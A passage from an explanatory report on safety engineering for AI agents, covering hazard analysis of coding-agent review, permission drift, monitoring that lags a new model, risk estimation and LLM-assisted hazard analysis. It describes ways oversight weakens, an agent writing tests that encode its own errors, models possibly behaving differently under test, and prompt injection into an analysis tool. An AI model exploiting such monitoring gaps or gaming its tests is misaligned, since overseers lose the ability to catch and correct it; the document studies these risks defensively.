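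Analysts therefore describe work as people actually do it ("work-as-done") rather than as managers or manuals imagine it ("work-as-imagined"). They list the functions in that work, describe how the output of each varies, look for ways the variations could combine, and recommend how to monitor or dampen them.

A function is an activity that produces a result. Analysts describe it using up to six aspects. The table lists them for the review of an agent's code.

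| Aspect | Meaning | Example for code review |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A pull request |
| Output | The result | Code in the live product |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The automated tests are working |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Reviewers' time |
| Control | What regulates the function | Review rules and the monitoring system's risk score |
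| Time | When the function must happen, or for how long | The release date |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an input, control or other aspect of the second. The risk score, for example, is an output of monitoring and a control on review. Aspects other than inputs and outputs capture influences that an ordinary flow chart leaves out, such as one set of rules that governs several activities.

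Analysts describe how an output varies in timing and precision. It may come too early, on time, too late or never, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. An acceptable output is usable, but the recipient has to adjust. To keep the model small, analysts study variation only in foreground functions and treat background functions as constant.

By default, FRAM analysts assume that technology varies little, that people vary often and widely, and that organisations vary widely but slowly. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop the assumption about technology, because a coding agent works at machine speed and its output varies as much as a person's.

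### Six functions and an accident without a failure

Their model has four foreground functions and two background functions.

| Function | Who performs it | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Vague instructions, or approval without reading |
| Generate and run code changes | Agent | Subtly wrong code with a convincing explanation |
| Add changes to the product | Automated tests and human reviewers | Anything from careful review to a quick glance |
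| Monitor the agent | Monitoring software and analysts | A missed problem or a late risk score |
| Provide computing and access | Platform engineers | Treated as constant |
| Set policies and permissions | Managers, safety and security teams | Treated as constant, except when studying drift |

An invented example shows how ordinary variations in daily work can combine to cause harm. An online shop wants to let customers download their order history. The developer asks the agent for this feature but does not mention that customers may see only their own orders, because any colleague would know that. The agent removes a permission check that seems to duplicate another one, and explains why. The reviewer has a release due that afternoon, finds the explanation reasonable, sees that the tests pass and approves the change. Monitoring software flags the missing check half an hour later, but the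 code is already live and customers can download one another's orders.

The developer's request was slightly vague, the agent's reasoning slightly wrong, the review slightly quick and the alert slightly late. Each of these four functions went about as well as on any other day, so an investigator looking for a failed part would not find one.

The review matters most in this model because the reviewer has to turn the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and the risk score into a single yes or no. Monitoring usually happens after the agent finishes a session, so the reviewer may have to decide without the score.

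### Safeguards that loosen together

The same company policies govern the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitoring. In the first of their four patterns, Carlucci and colleagues describe how all of these could drift over weeks and months. Staff get permission exceptions and keep them. Analysts delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the agent submits more and more code. Each decision is sensible on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so their effects on the safeguards add up.

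The combined effect can be much larger than any single change. Suppose permissions, review and monitoring each miss 10% of dangerous changes, and do so independently. The share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If each safeguard loosens until it misses 20%, the share becomes:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000

A manager who checks one safeguard at a time would see its misses double, while eight times as many dangerous changes reach the product.

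Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence that permissions loosen. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Most of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

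Users also approved 97% of the requests they still received. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the approval fatigue described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

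The low overall rate may exaggerate the problem, because the testers had little at stake in an artificial environment and Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline during sessions is harder to explain this way, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

Users can approve fewer actions and still oversee an agent closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approval but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some may just have disliked the design, but they were evidently reading the plans. A company might get more scrutiny by asking users to review one plan than by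 asking them to approve 50 commands.

### A new model with old monitoring

Drift takes months, but a new model can make the monitoring outdated overnight because analysts set the alert thresholds to fit the old model's behavior. For example, they might have set an alert for sessions longer than an hour because the old model worked that long only when something had gone wrong. A faster model could cause the same trouble in ten minutes without triggering the alert. Managers would then see fewer alerts and might conclude that the new model was safer.

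Carlucci and colleagues consider an AI developer that gives its staff a new model before it has finished testing the model or updating the monitoring. A customer may get no warning that the model has changed. If its supplier offers fixed versions, the company can stay on the old one until it has checked the monitoring against the new one. For that check, the team needs recordings of the new model attempting test tasks, including some that are likely to go wrong. Recordings of the old model are not enough, because unchanged monitoring software will give much the same results on them as before.

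### Agent-written code as the standard

A coding agent reads the company's existing code before it writes more, including its own earlier work that reviewers accepted. Over months, the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' sense of what is normal come to reflect the agent's earlier judgements. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias can enter the tests that should catch it.

Tests can stop protecting against errors when a coding agent writes them to match its own mistakes. For example, a company's rules require it to add up the tax on an invoice before rounding to the nearest cent, but the agent rounds each line first. On three items that each carry 33.4 cents of tax, it charges 99 cents instead of $1.00. It also writes a test that expects 99 cents, so the test passes. When someone later asks for a refund feature, the agent copies the same method. A developer who corrects the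 rounding sees the test fail and may assume that the correction is wrong.

This resembles the way cheating spread through shared records in Vaid's experiments, but it can happen without anyone cheating. The remedy is a standard that the agent did not write. For example, an accountant could work out 20 invoices by hand, and the company could keep them where the agent cannot change them.

Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from the structure of their model and did not measure it in a real codebase. A company could look for it by counting how many of the tests on its most important code came from the agent.

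### Reviewers and the agent's explanation

The agent submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer usually reads before or alongside the code. Carlucci and colleagues expect that the reviewer will then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of independently judging whether the change is safe. They argue that this anchoring affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. It can reinforce automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough.

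An experiment with 86 Python programmers supports part of this argument. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed them assertions written by a language model, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and felt equally confident about both. Explanations did not help overall. With poor explanations, the programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none. A single assertion is much smaller than a typical code change, so the size of the effect may differ in real reviews.

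Other evidence suggests that developers are wary of AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. These figures describe self-reported behavior.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to a language model. The participants read the labelled parts as thoroughly as the rest and spent more time on them, up to 60% more when the code was complex. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

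These findings are compatible, because a reviewer can distrust AI in general, spend longer on its code and still accept a wrong change that comes with a good explanation. The complexity of the code may matter more than who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect, but greater complexity led the developers to accept more incorrect changes.

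One inexpensive countermeasure is to have reviewers read the developer's original request and note what the change should and must not do before they read the agent's explanation. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 participants already used the request in their reviews. A company can test whether this order helps by planting faults in some test changes and comparing how many faults reviewers catch with each reading order.

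### Missing owners and a late stop command

Safeguards also weaken when nobody is responsible for maintaining them. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such gaps using Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced at MIT in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015). An analyst turns a written description of how a system is supposed to operate into a control structure, then looks for missing or conflicting responsibilities, incomplete feedback loops and poor coordination.

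*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) applies the method to a US plan for air traffic control. The plan made controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping each aircraft on its assigned path. These duties conflict if the assigned path leads towards another aircraft, so Fleming and Leveson proposed a rule that keeping aircraft apart comes first. An earlier analysis had listed "human error" as the cause of one hazard, which gave the designers little guidance on what to change.

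STECA identified about 50 gaps in the AI developers' published documents and the relevant laws. The analysis found no named role for maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the agent, or reporting incidents to the regulator. It found software that enforces permissions but nobody responsible for keeping them up to date. It also found that an executive may expand deployment by approving temporary use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody is named who may reduce deployment.

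That last finding is somewhat overstated. The researchers' own list of controls gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment in general, but no one is named as responsible for pulling back a model that is already in use. The companies may also have filled these gaps internally without publishing the details.

An ordinary company can check its AI policy in an afternoon by writing down, for each rule, who applies it, who may change it, and how that person would learn that it had stopped working. The policy should name someone who can withdraw permissions as well as someone who can grant them, because otherwise exceptions will accumulate.

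STPA, the third method in the analysis, revealed a timing problem. The safety team can stop the agent, but the command is unsafe if it comes after the agent has produced something harmful. This delay may occur because the team recognises the danger but waits for authorisation, or because the alert sits in a queue. In the online shop, stopping the agent after the alert would have left the faulty code running. The shop could instead hold changes to sensitive code until the risk score arrives, or slow the agent to a pace its reviewers and monitoring can match.

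### What the FRAM analysis assumes

FRAM depends on observing work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe work-as-imagined. Their four patterns are therefore plausible consequences of the structure and have not been confirmed at any company. A company can study its actual work by interviewing its developers, sitting in on reviews and comparing the logs with the written rules.

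The results also depend on the analyst's judgement. Another team might divide the work into different functions and find different patterns. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two of their early ideas, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. FRAM's flexibility is a weakness because an analyst can describe almost any accident afterwards as a combination of ordinary variations. A pattern is more convincing if it predicts a change the company can measure.

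FRAM analysts also assume that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. If an attacker or the agent deliberately works against the safeguards, the company needs methods that account for an opponent, such as the adaptive testing used for data-leak filters.

Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the hazards, because there is too little public data on how often they occur or how much harm they cause. Each company has to set its own priorities from its own records.

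### Indicators a company can track

Carlucci and colleagues recommend regularly measuring whether safeguards still work, since practice can change while the written policy stays the same. The table lists indicators for an ordinary company, based on their suggestions and the four patterns.

| Indicator | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number and age of permission exceptions | Exceptions outlast the tasks that needed them | One broad exception replaces ten narrow ones, so the number falls |
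| Agent-written changes per reviewer | Reviewers have less time for each change | The count includes reviews by AI agents |
| Time from alert to action | The team acts after the change is live | The average hides the slowest cases |
| Monitoring checks after a model change | Staff use the new model before anyone has run the checks | The team tests only recordings of the old model |
| Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | The share falls | Reviewers learn to recognise the planted faults |

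If a coding agent submits more changes and review hours stay the same, reviewers have less time for each change. Five reviewers who each spend six hours a week on agent-written code have 30 minutes per change if the agent submits 60 changes a week, but only 10 minutes if it submits 180. Agent-written changes may also need more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

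A company should count human reviews separately from those by AI agents. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. A company that requires human approval will have higher rates of review and human involvement, but its total number of completed reviews could still rise while the number done by people falls.

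The time from alert to action leaves out the delay before the alert. If the monitoring software takes 30 minutes to flag a change and the team responds in 10, the team acts after 40 minutes. That is too late if changes usually go live after 20 minutes, even though the recorded response time is only 10. The company should therefore also record how long each change had been live before somebody acted.

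The company should decide in advance how it will respond to each warning sign. For example, exceptions could expire after 30 days unless someone renews them, and the company could give the agent less work when review time per change falls below a set minimum. Managers should also compare the indicators. If exceptions are getting older, reviews shorter and responses slower, the safeguards may be weakening together even though no single figure has crossed its limit.

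## Estimating how often an agent will cause a loss

Even without good public data, a company has to decide whether to deploy an agent and how much to spend on safeguards. Both decisions depend partly on how often the agent will cause losses. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the engineering method for estimating the frequency of accidents that have rarely or never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a version for AI.

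Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) became prominent in the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power, chemicals and other industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces PRA's basic logic to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The analysts had almost no reactor disasters to count, so they broke a disaster down into smaller events that engineers could observe, gave each one a probability and combined the results.

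Estimating how often a system will cause a loss works best when the system has separate parts with known failure rates. A language model has no such parts, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask for estimates in broad bands, most of them a factor of ten wide.

### From hazards to a report card

The assessors first list the system's aspects in four categories: what it can do, what it knows, what its tools and surroundings let it do, and which people or institutions it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm could result if that aspect alone were as strong as it plausibly could be. They consider harm the system could cause by doing its task well, as well as harm from its mistakes. For example, an agent that pays suppliers might misread an amount, but it might also make a payment to a fraudster quickly and without error.

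Assessors describe how each hazard could lead to harm, step by step, and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. Test results can inform these estimates. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence of how likely the filter is to fail, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

Each finished scenario gets a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects, the highest level overall, and a chart of six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate matrix counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasons for every estimate.

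Using the highest level as the overall score avoids hiding a serious risk in an average. It also means that writing more scenarios can raise the score but can't lower it, and that forty moderate risks get the same score as one. The matrix shows the difference, so a manager should read it alongside the report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on judgement and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. They leave measuring the consistency between assessors to future studies. The framework's software was an early version in initial user testing.

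### A payments agent as an event tree

An event tree starts with one initiating event and branches at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. In this invented example, a manufacturer's agent pays suppliers, and fraudsters email it about 50 times a year asking it to change a supplier's bank details. If the agent accepts a change, a clerk phones the supplier to confirm it.

```
Fraudulent request to change bank details: 50 a year
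├── Agent rejects it (90%): 45 a year, no loss
└── Agent accepts it (10%)
    ├── Clerk's phone call exposes it (80%): 4 a year, no loss
    └── Clerk misses it (20%)
        ├── Bank recovers the payment (50%): 0.5 a year, $2,000 each
        └── Bank does not recover it (50%): 0.5 a year, $80,000 each
```

Multiplying along the lowest branch gives the frequency of the worst outcome:

50 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.5 a year

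The company should expect to lose $80,000 about once every two years. Including the smaller costs of recovered payments, its average loss is $41,000 a year.

Each percentage applies only to the cases that reach that branch. The clerk therefore misses 20% of the frauds that have already fooled the agent, and these may be the most convincing ones. If the agent also updates the supplier's phone number from the same email, the clerk will call the fraudster. The clerk would then miss nearly every fraud, and the worst outcome would happen about 2.5 times a year.

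The framework's scales do not suit this company. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so an $80,000 loss falls below the scale. The highest likelihood level covers a 10% chance to near certainty over the assessment period, so a loss every two years and a loss every week get the same rating. A company could keep the method but use severity bands that start at, say, $1,000 and frequency bands that go up to several times a day.

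Uncertainties in these rates also multiply. Suppose the company knows only that the agent accepts between 3% and 30% of fraudulent requests and that the clerk misses between 7% and 60% of those. The worst outcome could then happen anywhere from once in 19 years to 4.5 times a year. Of the rates the tree includes, the agent's is a good one to measure first because it is easy to test. If the agent accepts 20 of 200 realistic fake requests, its true rate for such requests is probably between 6% and 15%.

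### What clean tests can establish

Tests are harder to interpret when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the payments agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a wrong payment. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the usual shortcut, the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of clean runs to get an upper bound on the failure rate. Here the bound is about 0.1% per run, which allows about ten wrong payments a month if the agent makes 10,000 runs. The agent may do much better, but the tests cannot establish that. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one wrong payment a month.

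A 0.1% rate of wrong payments sounds low only because it is measured per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong payment in a month is over 99.9%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that choosing to measure risk per run or per month can make the same system look low-risk or high-risk under the European Union's AI law.

A few clean runs are very weak evidence that an agent rarely fails. *Scan the Skill* considers a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten approved actions without a failure. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. They also show only how the agent performs with a reviewer. If the reviewer was correcting the agent's mistakes, the agent will do worse alone.

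The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real work. Suppose the company tests the agent on clean invoices from its archive, but 2% of real invoices are poor scans and the agent gets 10% of those wrong. The real failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the calculated upper bound, and testing more clean invoices would not reveal it. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

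Runs must also be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against counting repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 invoices processed 30 times each, and the agent nearly always handles the same invoice the same way, they provide little more evidence than 100 runs. The bound then rises to about 3%, or 300 wrong payments a month. Repeated runs in the database experiment nearly always ended the same way.

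A supplier that advertises a failure rate of 0% should say how many different tasks it used and how it rounded the figure. An agent that fails none of 20 tasks could still have a true failure rate of 14%, and a measured rate of 0.4% rounds to 0%.

A bound on how often an agent will cause a loss applies only to the version tested. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can reuse old logs to assess a planned change only if everything else stays the same. An unannounced update to a tool, or to the model behind an unchanged name, breaks this condition. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for multi-step tasks depend on assumptions that audits do not test. A company should report the model version, the source of the test cases and the number of distinct tasks alongside any bound.

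### What incident reports can establish

Incident reports avoid one weakness of tests because they describe what happened in real use. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, for events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They recorded how each event became public and whether it harmed anyone.

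| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| The system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Somebody disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The overall share with harm, 38%, depends on this mixture. If researchers published another hundred demonstrations, the share would fall without agents becoming any safer.

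The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems include actual harm, compared with 8% of those involving assistants. Autonomy may make agents more dangerous, but this difference doesn't show that it does, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosed vulnerabilities or demonstrations, while over half of the records for autonomous systems are observed attacks or failures.

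Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the registry because it lacks usage figures, which Pan and colleagues point out are necessary. People also seldom report cases where a safeguard worked. Similarly, NASA says that reports to its voluntary aviation safety system cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen overall.

The registry is more useful for finding initiating events. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests, and found that every test involved an attacker. A company that used only those tests would miss accidents like the PocketOS deletion. However, the registry's second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so there is no independent measure of how consistently people would apply them. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

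*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 of 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source projects. Among the 361 faults with a recorded cause, 28% came from mismatched data formats, as when a model returns text but the next component needs a number. Another 22% came from changes in outside software. Strange behaviour by the agent made up only 7% of the recorded symptoms.

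These percentages are of little use for estimating how often an agent will cause a loss. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. The sample includes only closed reports and accepted fixes, and like the GitHub failures that Li, Bahsoon and Chen classified, it probably favours faults that developers notice easily. Shah and colleagues chose 385 cases so that the percentages would be within about five points of those for all 13,602 items. That margin applies to the mix of reported faults, not to how often a fault occurs per run.

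A company can still use the results to choose tests. The payments software could reject any amount in an unexpected format, and engineers could rerun the tests whenever an outside library changes.

### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of quantification argue that a company cannot avoid making an estimate. A manager who approves an agent without a figure has still judged the risk low enough, but nobody can check the reasoning. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a rough estimate with written assumptions is a better basis for decisions than calling a risk "plausible". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which an organisation first sets a tolerable level of risk, then compares the estimated risk with it before deploying a system.

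Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a cybersecurity method, estimates risk in money by multiplying how often a loss event happens by how much each event costs. In a full analysis, the analyst enters ranges for both, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations to estimate how likely a very expensive year is.

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* gives the example of an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them. It assumes that 0.5% of the checks lead to an email that reads like a legal threat, and that each such email costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. It estimates the annual loss at $6 million to $12 million.

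A mistake in the example shows how sensitive such totals are to their inputs. It counts 2.5 bad emails a week, but 0.5% of 500 emails a day is 2.5 a day, or about 900 a year. At the low estimate of $50,000 each, they would cost about $46 million a year. The calculation also assumes that every bad email leads to a costly dispute. If only one in a hundred does, the total falls to about $460,000. The example includes no evidence for any of these rates.

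These errors affect the recommendation less than they affect the total. The FAIR Institute recommends having a person review and send each email, as part of controls costing $80,000. At $50,000 per dispute, the controls would pay for themselves by preventing two disputes, not counting the reviewers' time. A manager can judge whether two disputes are likely without relying on any of the annual totals.

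Khlaaf objects to relying on hardware methods because software failures come from design flaws. Nobody yet has a sound method for estimating how often an AI system will fail, so a precise-looking probability can give false confidence.

Khlaaf nevertheless uses a hazard risk index based on the scales in MIL-STD-882E, with severity numbered from 1 to 4 and frequency lettered from A to E. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin gets 2B, meaning the hazard is critical and probable. The team recalculates the index after adding safeguards. The index helps a team compare hazards, but how to choose the frequency letter is outside the paper's scope.

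A failure caused by a design flaw can still have a rate. Suppose the payments agent misreads every invoice that lists two currencies, and one invoice in 2,000 lists two. The agent will fail on 0.05% of invoices, even though the failure isn't random. But this rate depends on the company's current mix of invoices as much as on the agent. It will double if the company takes on twice as many foreign suppliers, and it will be a poor guide to future failures if a fraudster discovers the flaw and sends only invoices with two currencies.

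A company can reasonably estimate rates for ordinary mistakes in stable work, where it can count both the runs and the failures. Khlaaf's caution still applies to new uses and deliberate attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that experts have not agreed on the best methods for modelling AI risk, so a company should be suspicious of any single figure from a supplier.

### When to use bands and when to use severity alone

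A range is precise enough if every value in it leads to the same decision. With the wide ranges above, the unrecovered frauds cost the manufacturer between $4,200 and $360,000 a year. Suppose that requiring the clerk to use a phone number already on file costs $2,000 a year and stops most of these frauds. The rule is worth its cost at either end of the range, so the company doesn't need a better estimate to adopt it. Hiring another clerk for $100,000 would make sense only towards the upper end, so the company should first test the agent with fake requests to narrow the range.

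A company should decide on severity alone if it could not survive the loss and cannot realistically show that the loss is rare enough. Suppose one wrong payment could empty the manufacturer's bank account, and the owners would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of that each year. At 120,000 runs a year, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 120 million. Showing this would take 360 million runs without a failure by the rule of three, or 3,000 years of normal work.

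The same applies to harm that money cannot undo, such as a death or the publication of a trade secret, and to attacks whose frequency depends on what an attacker learns. The FAIR Institute itself starts with a rule that needs no probabilities, Meta's "Rule of Two". Like Willison's "lethal trifecta", it concerns agents that combine untrusted content, sensitive data and outside actions. The rule forbids combining all three in one session without reliable checks such as human approval.

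The manufacturer's payment service could refuse any transfer above $20,000 and stop making transfers after $50,000 in a day. The agent could still make mistakes, but none could empty the account while the limits held. The company would still need to check how easily somebody could raise or bypass the limits, which it can test in the same way as an agent's database permissions.

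## Language models as hazard analysts

A thorough hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time. STPA considers four types of unsafe control action for each control action. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions can therefore have 80 unsafe control actions, and that it can have 320 loss scenarios. An agent may change before a team has worked through such a list, so companies would like a language model to do some of the work. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%.

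*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory used GPT-4o to draft one chapter of a safety document for a reactor test facility. The experts who reviewed the draft made a more modest estimate, that such help would cut the writing effort by about half. Nobody measured the saving, and the chapter mostly described the plant, which is easier than finding its hazards. The laboratory's cloud provider was due to retire the model about a month after the report came out.

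### A tool that performs STPA

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that performs STPA with language models, then used it to analyse itself. The tool has five main parts and takes as input an engineer's short description of a system and its control actions.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Language model | Writes the losses, hazards, control structure, unsafe control actions and safety constraints |
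| Validators | Run eight checks in ordinary code for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links |
| Voting | Compares analyses of the same system by several models and reports where they disagree |
| Export check | Blocks the PDF and email versions while errors remain, unless the engineer records a reason to override it |
| Engineer | Reviews, corrects and adds to the results |

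Ordinary code creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a command. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it filled all 156 slots, even though some combinations seldom make sense, such as stopping a single email too soon. An engineer should therefore suspect padding when no slot is marked inapplicable.

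An early version of the voting method reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. The current version compares words, and in one set of runs it matched only 22% of the unsafe control actions. Comparing them by meaning matched 75%, so most of the apparent disagreement was in the wording.

### Hazards in the tool's own use

The self-analysis listed 15 hazards. One is that the model cites a safety standard that does not exist or belongs to another field, which makes a weak constraint look authoritative. The tool compares citations with a list of known standards. This should catch an invented standard, but it might miss a real medical standard cited for a car brake.

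Another problem is a broken link between a constraint and the unsafe control action it addresses, or between that action and the hazard it can lead to. Without those links, a reviewer cannot see which hazards have no constraint. Code can find a missing link, but somebody has to read the entries to notice a link to the wrong hazard.

A third hazard is that an engineer treats one random run as a settled result. The tool records the model, its settings and the exact input so that someone can repeat the run and compare the results. Another listed hazard is prompt injection, in which hostile text in the system description tells the model to leave out a hazard. A company that just asks a chatbot for a list of hazards faces all four problems, usually without the checks.

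### What the self-analysis proves

Tetteh and colleagues searched the self-analysis for keywords matching eight rules for governing such tools, such as keeping a log and recording the model's version. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered three.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt contained the eight rules, several of which specified unsafe control actions to raise. The models did not simply repeat the rules for every system, since the weaker pair covered none of them when it used the same prompt to analyse a car brake, an infusion pump and a drone. The weaker pair also analysed the tool without any rules, which is a cleaner test. It covered six of the eight in that run, but averaged 4.7 over three repeats. The models can evidently find some of these hazards without the rules, but the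 keyword search does not show whether they described them well.

The researchers also nearly accepted a result from one random run. An early run suggested that coverage jumped when the prompt contained the full set of rules. The jump disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings, and they published the failed replication.

In a separate test, the models received 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations. A set of 21 task-specific rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general list of principles for AI behaviour made almost no difference. So specific instructions help a model avoid known faults, but the test did not measure how many real hazards the model found.

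The number of unsafe control actions produced varied widely by model. On the three hardware systems, GPT-4o averaged 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. No independent safety engineers scored any of these analyses, so it is unknown how many of the additional 138 were useful.

### SAFARI

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with experts. Its benchmark contains 3,000 cases from the car industry, all about one malfunction in which a car produces drive force when it should not. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses. Two engineers then reviewed each case, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements.

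The models receive a driving situation, including the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby. They describe the hazardous event and who is at risk, then rate severity, exposure (how common the situation is) and controllability (how easily people can avoid harm). A fixed table in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level requires no special measures, and the rest run from A to D, with D the strictest.

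The test covered nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but their ratings were much worse, as the table shows. The measure is macro-F1, which gives rare and common ratings equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

| Rating | Best model | Simple fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Exposure | 0.32 | 0.11 |
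| Controllability | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Safety level | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The fixed rules are crude. One gives the highest severity to any case that involves a pedestrian or cyclist. The rules still beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability, and 5 on the safety level.

One typical error involved a car slowing down at a junction while someone crossed 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned level B. The model got severity and exposure right but rated the situation as hard to control, which raised the level to D.

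Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. The models wrongly chose "no special measures" for 14.9% of the cases that the experts placed in levels A to C. The figure rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. A manager might trust a rating more because it comes with a careful-looking explanation, even though it is less reliable.

The models also scored only about 0.2 out of 1 for describing how the malfunction leads to the accident. Wu and colleagues attribute this to missing context. In one case, a model wrote "straight urban road" where the experts had written "downhill". The published description of that case does not mention a slope, so the low score may be partly due to details that the models never received. Because every case in SAFARI starts from a known malfunction, the results do not show whether a model would have thought of the malfunction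 on its own.

### Suggesting candidates

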